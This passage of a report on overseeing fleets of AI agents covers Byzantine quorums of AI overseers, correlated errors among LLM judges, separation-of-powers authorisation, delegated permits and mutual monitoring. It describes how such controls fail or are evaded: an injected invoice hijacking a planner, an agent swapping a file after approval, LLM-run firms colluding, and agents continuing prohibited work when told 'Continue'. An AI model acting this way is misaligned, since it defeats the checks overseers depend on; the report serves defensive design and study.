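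*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) turned this idea into a protocol, usually called PBFT, that works on ordinary networks. If an agent asks to delete a shared folder, the ten overseers could decide as follows.

1. One overseer, the leader, sends its proposed decision to the other nine.
2. Each of the nine that accepts the proposal tells all the others. An overseer that can count seven supporters, including itself and the leader, knows that no rival proposal from this leader can also reach seven.
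3. That overseer sends everyone a message committing to the decision. Seven matching commitments make it final, even if the group has to replace the leader partway through.
4. The harness acts once four overseers report the same decision, because at least one of the four must be honest.

If the leader is silent or sends conflicting proposals, no proposal gathers seven supporters, and the overseers switch to another leader after a time limit. In the worst case, three faulty overseers lead in succession before an honest one takes over. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that relying on a leader can also lead a quorum to accept a mediocre answer when another member has a better one. It proposes a leaderless design in which evaluators score every answer and combine the scores so that a dishonest minority can't distort the result much.

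With ten overseers, the first step of PBFT takes 9 messages, the second 81 and the third 90, for a total of 180. For *n* overseers the total is 2*n*(*n* − 1), so 100 overseers would exchange 19,800 messages per decision and 1,000 would exchange nearly 2 million. Newer protocols reduce this growth. According to cloudstreet-dev's *PBFT*, an online guide, HotStuff reworks the protocol so that communication grows only in proportion to the number of participants.

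A group of ten overseers needs less computing to exchange messages than to make judgments. Castro and Liskov used their protocol to build a file-storage system that ran only 3% slower than a standard one. But each overseer also has to run a language model to judge each action. If all ten voted on each of the example fleet's 5 million daily actions, they would make 50 million judgments a day. If they voted only on the roughly 5,000 actions flagged by a first check in an earlier example, they would make about 50,000 judgments and send about 900,000 messages.

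### Agreement does not make a decision right

Lamport and colleagues required a solution to the Byzantine generals problem to meet two conditions: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. Neither condition requires the order to be a good one. Similarly, ten honest overseers could follow PBFT perfectly and still agree to let an agent delete the only copy of a customer's records.

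PBFT was designed for computers that run the same calculation on the same input, so a different answer is a sign of a fault. Honest overseers, however, can read the same log and disagree. If five want to allow an action and five want to block it, neither side has seven votes, and changing the leader won't help. The harness can resolve this by failing closed, which means blocking any action without seven approvals.

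Under that rule, three faulty overseers can't authorise an action unless four honest ones also approve it, but they can block many harmless actions. Suppose each honest overseer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the three faulty ones always vote the wrong way. The group would approve 3.3% of dangerous actions and block 79% of harmless ones. If all ten overseers were honest, those figures would be about 0.1% and 12%.

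#### What independent judges add

The case for voting on hard judgments rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right. With five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If the five judges are identical, they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

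The rule for counting votes matters as much as the number of votes. The table assumes that the example fleet has five independent overseers, each of which catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Votes needed to block an action | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer working alone | 80% | 5,000 |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 25,000 |
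| Three of five | 94.2% | one every 20 days |
| All five | 33% | almost none |

Majority voting improves both columns of the table only when the overseers are independent and each is usually right. The professional testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a majority of five such people would catch only 2%. Letting any one of them block a command would raise the figure to 52%, but would also cause more false alarms. If the five overseers were identical, every row of the table would match the first.

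### When overseers fail together

Real overseers fall somewhere between independent and identical. Reliability engineers often describe this with a common-cause formula. Let *p* be the chance that one overseer fails and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting every overseer. The chance that all *k* overseers fail together is then approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*k*

Suppose three overseers each miss 1% of harmful actions, and any one of them can block an action. If they fail independently, all three miss the same harmful action once in a million cases. If they share a tenth of their failures, this happens about once in a thousand. In the example fleet, which takes 5 harmful actions a day, one would go undetected every 550 years in the first case and every 200 days in the second.

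Nearly all of that risk comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on *k*, so ten overseers would also fail together about once in a thousand cases. The operator would do better to make each overseer more accurate or to reduce the share of failures they have in common. The formula simplifies by treating every failure as either private to one overseer or common to all, whereas a real flaw might affect four out of ten.

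### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong options are tempting to any reader, but a vote still can't correct an error that most of the voters share, whatever its cause.

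Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by both being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 95%, their similarity is 0.72, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty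 of the questions explained little of the rise.

They also found that models grade similar models too generously. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. The pattern held for all nine judges, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This supports Bisconti and colleagues' objection that AI overseers can share the biases of the agents they check.

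#### Nine judges, about two votes

Newer studies measure panels of judges directly. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, *r*, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. By the formula behind this estimate, adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. People often disagree on these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 independent judges on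 a different test, in which judges chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed.

Two other studies compare the result of a vote with that of the best single voter. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small language models that judge whether answers are correct, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on legal questions.

| Study and task | Judges voting | Majority vote | Best single judge |
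|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *SLMJury*, correctness of answers | 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the legal questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but counting votes often failed to find the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

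The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because an operator may not know in advance which judge is best. On Kohli's first set, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so voting did better than picking a judge at random. These tests also measure only ordinary errors, not the effects of an attack. If an attacker takes over one of ten overseers, the other nine can still outvote it, however similar they are, unless the same attack works on them too.

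Better models haven't solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Their average accuracy was 92%, so a majority of three independent judges would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right 93.3% of the time, because the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56, which left them with only 1.4 effective votes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge. This safety test is the closest of these tests to an overseer's work, but none of them asked models to catch an agent doing something dangerous.

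### Whether language models can reach agreement

PBFT's guarantees apply to overseers that follow the protocol exactly. Experiments suggest that letting the models discuss a decision until they agree works badly.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. Each round, they proposed a number, explained it and voted on whether to stop. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. For the better of the two models, mentioning that some agents might be malicious reduced success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones made agreement rarer still, though the group usually ran out of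 time and seldom settled on a bad number. An overseer that fails closed would block the action when time ran out, which is inconvenient but safe.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of saboteurs. The bound allows up to seven saboteurs alongside 15 honest agents, but agreement often failed with fewer. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a suitable procedure exists, not that a language model will follow one when asked.

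They then added a few lines of ordinary software that filtered out the *f* highest and *f* lowest of the other agents' proposals before each agent saw them. Agreement rose to almost 100%. In one set of ten trials with two saboteurs, it rose from 10% to 100%. The filter also worked when the researchers assumed six saboteurs and there were fewer, which is useful because an operator rarely knows the real number. However, the saboteurs were easy to filter out because they proposed numbers near the ends of the range. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer saboteur could evade the filter by proposing less extreme numbers.

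Both studies used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so newer models may negotiate better. But an operator doesn't need to rely on that, because the models can judge the action while ordinary software delivers the messages, counts the votes and enforces the quorum. For risk scores, the software could discard the three highest and three lowest of ten scores. If at most three overseers are faulty, every remaining score would lie within the range of the honest ones.

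### DeVadoss and Artzt's proposal

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building AI systems this way from the start, and Chenu Melchior's architecture also makes use of consensus. In their design, at least 3*f* + 1 AI modules receive the same input and each proposes an action. The modules run in isolation, so that one can influence another only through its vote, and the system acts once a quorum of 2*f* + 1 agrees. For important decisions they recommend PBFT over a simple vote. A supervisor restarts or replaces any module that the others keep outvoting. To avoid shared failures, the modules should differ in architecture, training data and hardware, and ideally come from different vendors.

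The design deals well with a module that crashes or that an attacker controls. It needs at least four times as much computing as a single module, which deVadoss and Artzt accept may be impractical for very large models. They report no experiments, and their main assumption is that different modules will make different mistakes. They note that modules with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". Given the 1.4 effective votes among three frontier models, such agreement looks normal for current AI systems.

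Some of their examples may not provide the intended protection. One, for an AI assistant, compares answers from three instances of a model, each with slightly different training or prompts. Three is too few to tolerate even one Byzantine fault, and instances of one model are likely to share many errors. Another example has five modules, one of them faulty, and acts after three or four sign off. The threshold must be four to be safe, because two groups of three might have only the faulty module in common.

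In DeVadoss and Artzt's example of a self-driving car, four modules identify an object as a plastic bag, a fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. That is sensible if the modules' errors are independent. But if the four rely on similar cameras and the fifth uses radar, the fifth may be the only one able to detect the mistake. The supervisor could make things worse by restarting a module for repeatedly disagreeing when that module is right. When a wrong approval does far more damage than a needless stop, a better rule is to require a quorum to act and let a small minority pause the action. DeVadoss and Artzt discuss adjusting the threshold in this way but don't apply it to the car.

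They also suggest that future systems could give more weight to modules that report high confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that a malicious agent can exploit existing schemes of this kind by claiming to be confident. In its method, the agents that receive an answer judge how much confidence the answer deserves.

*AI safety*, Artzt and deVadoss's shorter article for lawyers, dismisses attempts to build safety into a single model as futile, but their longer paper recommends adding voting to careful training and testing. The evidence supports the longer paper, because a vote among models can't be much better than the judgment they share.

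### Mixing different kinds of overseer

Choosing models from different developers, the usual remedy for shared errors, helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all between models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Using several developers still protects against some failures, such as a faulty update or a stolen password at one company.

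Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When they added five of these weaker judges to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because ties counted as errors and only the six-judge panel could tie. The three best frontier judges did better without the others, at 93.3%. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%.

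Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities, on a million test cases each. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper, attributes this to programmers' tendency to make similar mistakes in similar tricky places. Diverse versions can still be useful, but engineers can't calculate the reliability of the group by multiplying the failure rates of its members.

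Language models have even more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods. Overseers might differ more if they used different evidence or methods, for example if one read the agent's reasoning, another watched network traffic and a third applied fixed rules. DeVadoss and Artzt describe a version of this idea in the Space Shuttle, where four main computers ran the same software and voted, while a fifth ran independently written software as a backup in case all four had the same bug.

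An operator can also measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the panel on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to find out how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. More sophisticated ways of counting votes do not replace this testing. In Kohli's tests, established methods of weighting the judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because its judges were not independent.

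People are another source of different judgments. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the sentence questions, about twice as many as the nine models, although the method treats people as interchangeable and may overstate their effective votes. Asking people only when the models disagree would save human time. On Kohli's first set, people would have reviewed 68% of the questions and seen 90% of the panel's mistakes. The models were unanimous on the remaining mistakes, so people would find those only by also checking some unanimous answers.

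## Splitting authority so that no agent can act alone

When overseers vote, they all answer the same question, so a mistake that most of them share decides the outcome. An operator can instead split an action into separate jobs and give each job to a component that lacks the power to do the others. Companies have long handled payments this way, barring the employee who enters an invoice from also approving it. Accountants call this separation of duties, and several proposals from 2026 apply it to agents, often under the political term "separation of powers".

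### One payment, three powers

Suppose an agent in an accounts department reads an invoice for $480 and decides to pay it. *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (Xiang, 2026) describes a design called Policy–Execution–Authorization (PEA), in which the payment would pass through three layers.

1. The policy layer proposes the payment. It contains the language model that does the planning, and it fills in a form with fixed fields for the type of action, the account and the amount. The other layers treat the form as untrusted.
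2. The authorisation layer decides. It looks up which permissions the task needs in a table that people maintain, compares the proposal with the user's original request, applies fixed rules and, where the policy requires it, asks a person. If every check passes, it issues a token, a signed digital permit. Here the token might allow one transfer of up to $500 within 120 seconds.
3. The execution layer checks the token, makes the transfer and cancels the token so that nobody can use it again.

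An audit log records what happened. The planning model can't read the log, because a model that saw why earlier proposals failed might learn how to get around the rules.

Telling a model to ask for approval is a poor substitute for splitting authority. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three language models to require approval for dangerous operations, and they still permitted 78% of them. Jing then tested a system with a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor that reviews the log on a schedule. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time under the full system. Without the operating system's sandbox, the full system's rate rose to 30.8%.

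Building the system also exposed faults that weren't apparent from reading the design. In an early version, the gate recorded only a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for one file, swap in another and have the executor run it. An approval now covers the exact contents of the file and works only once.

### Which failures the split blocks

If an attacker hides instructions in the invoice and takes over the planner, the planner can propose a transfer to the attacker's account, but it can't issue a token or reach the bank. *Parallax* (2026) applies the same principle, that the part of a system that reasons must not be able to execute actions. It traces the idea to OpenSSH, a remote-login program that runs most of its code without its most powerful privileges.

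Xiang's prototype blocked all 10,000 inputs designed to trigger an unauthorised action. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about three in 10,000, and the actions took place in a mock environment. A planner that uses only permitted actions for a purpose the user never requested is harder to stop. To catch this, PEA scores how similar each proposal is in meaning to the original request. On tasks built to defeat this check, 3.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 41.2% without it, and the check rejected 4.8% of legitimate proposals. Xiang's formal guarantee doesn't cover planners that disguise a different goal well enough to pass the check. Xiang acknowledges this and also recommends safety training and human oversight.

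PEA gives much less protection against its other two layers. The execution layer carries out whatever a valid token permits, so a compromised authoriser could pay anyone. Xiang assumes that the authorisation rules and the execution gate are trustworthy. An operator who didn't want to rely on that assumption could have the bank itself check for signatures from both the planner and the authoriser, so that no single component could move money.

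A wrong rule defeats any such arrangement. If someone sets the payment limit at $50,000 instead of $5,000, every component can work correctly and still let an agent overpay. A restriction can also be left out of the token. If the manager said to pay only approved suppliers but the token records only the amount, a payment can break the policy even though the token is genuine. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that checking a credential's authenticity doesn't recover the missing restriction. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* adds that authority may be valid when someone grants it but not when the agent acts, for example because the manager has since left the company. PEA's tokens last between 30 seconds and five minutes, which leaves less time for such changes.

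An attacker can also mislead the authoriser. If the authoriser takes the supplier's bank details from the planner's form, it will approve a forged invoice. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) therefore requires that some component other than the agent under evaluation confirm the facts that decide the outcome. The authoriser could look up the account number in a supplier database that the agent can't edit.

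Separation also fails if the components collude. Jing cites an industry warning that agents, unlike employees, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another, but does not test for collusion. Xiang reduces the risks of collusion and shared errors by using fixed rules for the final veto and different models for the checks that need judgment.

Dividing the authorisation step itself among several gates can make matters worse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an action that needs separate decisions from a firewall, an identity check, a device check and a data check, each of which has only part of the context. It proposes that one component with access to the agent's full intent and history make the decision, and that the four gates enforce it. This design is compatible with separating the planner from the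 authoriser, but it keeps authorisation central.

### Permissions that narrow at each step

Agents often pass work to other agents, which then need permissions of their own. Suppose the accounts agent may pay any of ten suppliers up to $500 each until 5 p.m. It asks a sub-agent to pay one of them and gives it a permit to pay only that supplier, up to $200, within ten minutes. If an attacker takes over the sub-agent, the loss is at most $200 instead of $5,000.

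Engineers call this attenuation. If *T* is the original permit and *T*′ the one derived from it, then

actions(*T*′) ⊆ actions(*T*), scope(*T*′) ⊆ scope(*T*), constraints(*T*′) ⊇ constraints(*T*)

The new permit can drop rights or add conditions, but it can't add rights or remove conditions. In *AgentCap* (2026), the delegating agent signs the new permit. When the sub-agent uses it, software works back from the newest permit to the original. At each step, it checks that the signature is valid, that the permit is no broader than its parent, and that nobody has revoked it. Rules also limit which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times they may pass a right on. Recording the chain is not enough. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an existing standard for exchanging credentials can list every party in a chain without narrowing anyone's rights.

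Narrow permits can still grant too much authority in total. If the accounts agent has $500 left to spend and gives ten sub-agents a permit for $500 each, every permit is valid but together they allow $5,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) concludes that narrowing alone can't settle which sub-agent may use the remaining money. The sub-agents have to consult a shared record of the balance, which means they all depend on a central point again. Actions that are permitted individually can also be dangerous in combination, such as reading customer records and sending email.

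A permit can easily specify an amount or a deadline, but a scope such as "whatever the audit requires" is hard to define. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls describing a task's scope precisely an unsolved problem, and describes narrowing permits at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

### Melchior's five mechanisms

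Melchior, of Al Ain University, combines separated powers with four other mechanisms. The proposal is on Zenodo, a repository that doesn't require peer review. Its abstract names the mechanisms and their purposes but mentions no implementation or experiment. The inputs and outputs in the table are the minimum a working version would need, not Melchior's specification.

| Mechanism | Purpose | Input needed | Output |
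|---|---|---|---|
| Self-model verification | Let an agent detect manipulation of its own state | The agent's current instructions and memory, and a trusted fingerprint of them | A match or an alarm |
| Separated powers | Prevent any agent from acting alone | A proposed action | Another agent's approval or refusal |
| Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus | Withstand compromised members of the governing group | The members' votes | One binding decision |
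| Authority hierarchy | Manage authority under constitutional rules that nobody can change | A request, the agent's rank and the rules | Permission or refusal |
| Investigation with due process | Examine suspected violations fairly | An accusation, the logs and the agent's response | A finding and possibly a sanction |

For the $480 payment, the fingerprint check could reveal that an attacker had rewritten the agent's instructions. Separated powers would stop the agent from approving its own payment, and the hierarchy would determine which agents could approve that amount. For a much larger payment, a group of ten could vote, and the result would still be reliable if three members were compromised. If money still went missing, investigators would examine the logs before anyone penalised the agent.

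A cryptographic fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character, so it works well for fixed instructions. It works less well for memory, which changes with every task, because something has to decide which changes are legitimate. An attacker who controls the agent's computer could also fake the result of the fingerprint check, so another component should run it. Due process protects healthy agents from false accusations by a compromised overseer, but the operator would have to decide whether to suspend an accused agent while the accusation is reviewed.

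Melchior claims that the five mechanisms together provide defence in depth and let AI systems govern one another without continuous human intervention. Researchers could test this by removing the mechanisms one at a time, as Xiang did with the parts of PEA. Removing PEA's veto based on fixed rules raised the success rate of attacks from 3.9% to 34.8%, and removing its comparison with the original request raised the rate to 21.3%.

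### A social contract for agents with different owners

PEA needs an operator who controls all three layers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a separation of powers that also covers agents belonging to different companies. Ruan calls an agent that plans, executes and evaluates its own work a "logic monopoly". Under the proposal, a legislative branch sets the terms of each task, an executive branch does the work on secure hardware, and an adjudicating branch verifies the result before releasing it. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, enforce the terms.

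Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical international financial settlement. The work is not peer-reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation, whose platform and digital currency the design uses.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose and vote on the rules for each task, ordinary software executes the work, and people settle disputes. Every agent has a human owner, who loses money if the agent breaks the rules. The agents decide what work to do, but people decide how to evaluate it, for example by setting how quickly an agent's reputation changes. Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 simulated agents, 15% of them adversarial, to test whether the system still works as the population grows.

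### Public penalties in a simulated market

Instead of approving each action, an institution can let agents act and penalise them afterwards. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a governance graph, a public set of rules that lists the possible standings of an agent, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. A component called the Oracle looks for evidence of a violation, and another called the Controller applies the penalties that the graph allows. Compliance pays for a selfish agent when

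chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from the violation

If a violation earns $300 and leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $600.

In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make, and higher output meant lower prices. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits. Earlier research had found that such firms tend to divide the market, each specialising in one product. The researchers compared specialisation and market concentration with competitive play and sorted the results into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

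They used six combinations of three models and ran the market 90 times under each condition.

| Condition | Mean tier | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban in each firm's instructions | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of firms running GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

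However, the Oracle penalised specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to score collusion. Two firms that each made equally small amounts of both products could have kept prices high and still scored well, although the Oracle also checked for firms that changed their behaviour together. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds and that a market of two firms is a narrow test.

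The experiment is good evidence that enforced penalties work better than written instructions. It did not test whether splitting authority helps, because no condition had a single component that both detected and punished violations. The mechanism is also centralized, since one Oracle and one Controller judge every firm.

### Who controls the rules

People still have to write the rules, interpret them in unclear cases and amend them when they turn out to be wrong. Xiang's results show how much security depends on how the rules are written. 2.1% of attacks succeeded under a strict policy that allowed 12 kinds of permission, compared with 7.4% under a looser policy that allowed 31, even though nothing ran without a valid token in either case.

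Xiang replies that every permission-based system has this burden, and that PEA makes it easier to manage because colleagues can review each version of a policy and a stricter policy never allows more actions. This reply is a reasonable answer to careless rule-writing, but not to an administrator who loosens the rules on purpose.

Melchior would make the constitutional rules immutable. That would stop an attacker from weakening them, but it would also stop anyone from correcting a mistake. The operator could presumably still shut the system down and start another with different rules, which is effectively the power to amend them.

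The authority to make rules can also be split. In the AAM/5C model, one person drafts a policy, two others must sign it, and a separate authority seals it where agents can't edit it. No employee can change a rule alone, though all of them may report to the same manager.

In AgentCity, a panel of at least five people can amend the constitution. Panel members can't rule on cases that involve their own agents, and each puts up a deposit that a two-thirds vote can take away. If the panel has the recommended seven members and their deposits together equal the project's value, bribing five of them would cost at least 71% of that value. Someone who could capture the whole value would still make a profit, though Ruan and Zhang consider such bribery irrational. The system also relies on "clerk" agents, supplied with the platform, to turn votes into contracts, and the current design treats them as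 trustworthy.

The governance graph is public, so a regulator can inspect the rules without access to the agents' private code, but being able to read the rules doesn't by itself give anyone a say in them. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that a few private firms are writing the rules for AI while the people who live under them have "no exit and no voice". Ruan concedes that it is still unclear when all participants would accept such institutions' decisions as legitimate.

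Even so, concentrated authority is easier to supervise when it covers rules rather than actions, because rules change far less often. If five people each spend four hours on a rule change, it takes 20 hours, whereas reviewing 1% of the example fleet's actions takes 833 hours every day. However, a bad rule affects all 10,000 agents at once.

### The cost in delay

Xiang estimates that PEA's checks add 100 to 185 milliseconds to an action, mostly because a language model has to read the output. At 185 milliseconds, an agent that takes 500 actions a day loses about a minute and a half. A ten-minute wait for a person's approval takes longer than 3,000 of these checks.

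Wrong refusals add more delay. Jing's system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. At that rate, a gate checking the 40,000 irreversible actions the example fleet might take each day would refuse about 4,400 harmless ones, and reviewing those at one minute each would occupy ten people. The benchmark included only 54 ordinary tasks, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

Splitting an action also requires more parts to work at the same time. If the planner, authoriser and executor each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time. Payments would then stop for about 26 hours a year instead of about nine.

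Penalties imposed after an action don't delay it, but they leave time for harm. In the market experiment, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. Making rules by vote is probably even slower. In AgentCity, agents debate for up to three rounds and rank the options, and 60% of members must take part. They repeat this process whenever they break a task into smaller ones. Ruan and Zhang therefore let software freeze suspicious work immediately, using thresholds that people set in advance, and the panel later decides whether to lift the freeze.

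## Agents that watch and report on one another

In the simulated market, penalties depended on a single Oracle detecting each violation. But an agent that exchanges messages with a faulty agent, or edits the same files, may notice the problem first. Under mutual monitoring, agents check their neighbours as they work and help isolate any that seem faulty.

Suppose an agent that tests software asks a neighbouring agent for the password to the customer database. The neighbour compares the request with the sender's task and scores how suspicious it is. If the score passes a threshold, the neighbour sends a warning and the evidence to the other agents that deal with the sender. They check their own records, and if enough of them agree, they stop reading the sender's messages and the harness suspends the sender's credentials. Bisconti and colleagues propose a milder version in which agents give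 less weight to a peer that breaks the rules.

Researchers often compare agents that monitor one another to an immune system. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) classes agents as susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated, much as epidemiologists class people. A vaccinated agent already has a defence, and a recovered agent can become susceptible again. The "infection" is usually in an agent's instructions, memory or files rather than in the model, so resetting the agent can remove it.

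If each agent in the example fleet read everything three neighbours did, the fleet would read 15 million actions a day, three times as many as a single monitor would. Agents could reduce this reading by checking only the messages and files they needed to read anyway, but they would then miss whatever their neighbours did elsewhere.

### When the watchers stay silent

Suppose three neighbours watch each agent, and each has a 30% chance of staying silent about a serious problem. If they decide independently, all three stay silent in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). That rises to 30% if their silence always has the same cause, such as a shared model that misclassifies the behaviour as normal work. Even if only a tenth of their silence has a common cause, the common-cause formula for overseers gives about 5%.

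A common cause is most likely when all three neighbours run the same model. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branch the same name.

The operator also has to decide how many reports are enough to isolate an agent. The table assumes that watchers are independent and that each wrongly reports a given healthy neighbour on 1% of days.

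| Reports needed, out of three | Faulty agents isolated | Healthy agents isolated per day, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97.3% | 297 |
| Two | 78.4% | 3 |
| Three | 34.3% | one every 100 days |

If agents were isolated after a single report and a person spent five minutes reviewing each wrongly isolated one, the reviews would take about 25 hours a day. Requiring two reports would cut this to 15 minutes a day, but more than a fifth of faulty agents would stay connected.

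### Stopping a fault before it spreads

Isolation is most valuable when a faulty agent can make others faulty. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt a standard model of epidemics to this problem. In its simplest form,

new cases per corrupted agent = contacts before isolation or recovery × chance that a contact adopts the behaviour

Suppose a corrupted agent passes its plan to four others an hour, and half of them adopt it. If its neighbours take an hour to isolate it, it corrupts two others. If each newly corrupted agent also corrupts two more, the tenth generation has 1,024 new cases, and the total is 2,047, including the first agent. If the neighbours isolate each corrupted agent after 15 minutes, it corrupts half an agent on average, and one case leads to about two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …).

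Acting four times faster therefore turns an outbreak that could reach most of the fleet into one that soon dies out. This is the best argument for local isolation, because a neighbouring agent can ignore a suspicious message at once, while a central team may need half an hour to decide. The model is only approximate, because in a real fleet growth slows as corrupted agents contact others that are already corrupted, and a shared fault can corrupt many agents without any contact.

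*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) also provides some evidence, from simulations of beliefs spreading among agents, that an established belief is harder to remove than to prevent. However, the operator can't contain every fault by cutting links between agents. Bisconti and colleagues point out that sparse networks slow the spread of errors but also make it harder for the group to correct them.

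Isolation also fails if it leaves a channel open. Wu and colleagues examined how 15 public code repositories set up agent tests. In one widely used setup, the researchers passed data between two supposedly separate containers over a network that the software had connected by default. Turning off the receiving container's network closed that path. Neighbouring agents that only ignored a suspect agent's messages would leave such paths and any shared files open.

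### How readily agents copy one another

Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents continue harmful work that another agent started. In each of 20 scenarios, they gave a model an ordinary task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or a record of unfinished work that ended just before the same prohibited action. In the last case, the only new instruction was "Continue". The table shows how often each model took the prohibited action.

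| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
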